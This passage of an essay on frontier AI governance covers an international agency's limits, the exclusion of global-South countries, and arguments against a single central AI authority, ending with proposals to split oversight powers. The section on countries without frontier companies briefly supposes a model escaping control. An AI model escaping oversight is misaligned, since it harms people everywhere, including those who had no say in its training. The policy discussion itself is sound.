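The agency would work much less well if companies refused to cooperate. It could not inspect an American laboratory without American consent, and Chatham House doubts that Washington or Beijing would accept enforceable agreements at present. The agency's founding members could partly solve this problem by requiring companies to accept inspections if they want to sell to those members' governments or hospitals. Together the members would be a large market, but a company that cared most about reaching superintelligence first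 might give up the sales.

### Countries without frontier companies

Most countries don't have a frontier AI company. Görgen complains that the governments of the global South were absent when Washington and the companies decided who would oversee the models. If a model escapes, people in Kenya and Brazil may suffer as much as people in California, despite having had no say in its training.

Chatham House explains that these countries have done little about it because many need American or Chinese technology, and their governments care more about getting that technology than about regulating it. If a small country imposed strict rules alone, companies might stop selling there.

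These countries deserve very little blame for decisions made in San Francisco, but they can still act. Any government can secure its own websites and have someone read security warnings the day they arrive. The Australian parliament got a senior OpenAI executive to fly to Australia and apologise. A reporting law would be much harder for a company to ignore if twenty countries adopted it instead of one.

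Chesterman and Hall argue that the main conflict is between the public and private companies rather than between East and West, since all governments are struggling with technology that companies develop with little oversight. This is a useful reminder that American and Indian officials share some interests. Their argument applies less to a country that expects to win the AI race, because its government may see its companies' power as its own.

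### The case against a central authority

So far, every gap in accountability has seemed to require a stronger federal agency or international body. Many people distrust that remedy for good reasons.

One risk is regulatory capture. AI Central argues that the White House Accord describes controls the six companies already have, so if Congress made it law, they would comply immediately while smaller rivals paid to catch up. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear a different kind of capture. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, they argue that nobody knows how to tell reliably whether a future model is dangerous, so an agency that approved models one by one might let companies continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval".

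Lobbying makes both outcomes more likely. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, also quoted by Common Dreams, says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and stopped the government from blocking a model unless catastrophic harm was imminent. That is awkward for Amodei, who now wants states to be largely free to adopt stronger protections. As a fair test, Bullock suggests writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

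The FRONTIER Act could also be abused, because it would let a single cabinet member, whom the president can dismiss, halt a company's work. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trump personally pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive after a scandal, and they did. A president who intervenes in who runs a company might also try to influence which companies receive emergency orders. Members of Congress are already criticizing the Commerce Department, which would issue those orders, for its handling of chip sales to China.

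A central authority can also be wrong. If a world agency adopts a useless test, every country may rely on it for years.

These objections are strongest against an authority that controls everything and answers to nobody, and weaker against public authority in general, because without it the same power stays with the companies. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would start by early 2027 and help define how companies report incidents. The companies would run it, so it could put their interests ahead of the public's from the start, and voters couldn't remove its leaders.

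Legislators can also divide the power. One agency could test models, another could decide whether to stop one, and a court could review each order. States could keep their own laws where these are stricter than the federal minimum. An official who orders a model stopped should have to publish her reasons and defend them before Congress, and so should an official who saw a serious warning and let the model go ahead. If officials had to explain only their decisions to stop a model, their safest course would be to do nothing.
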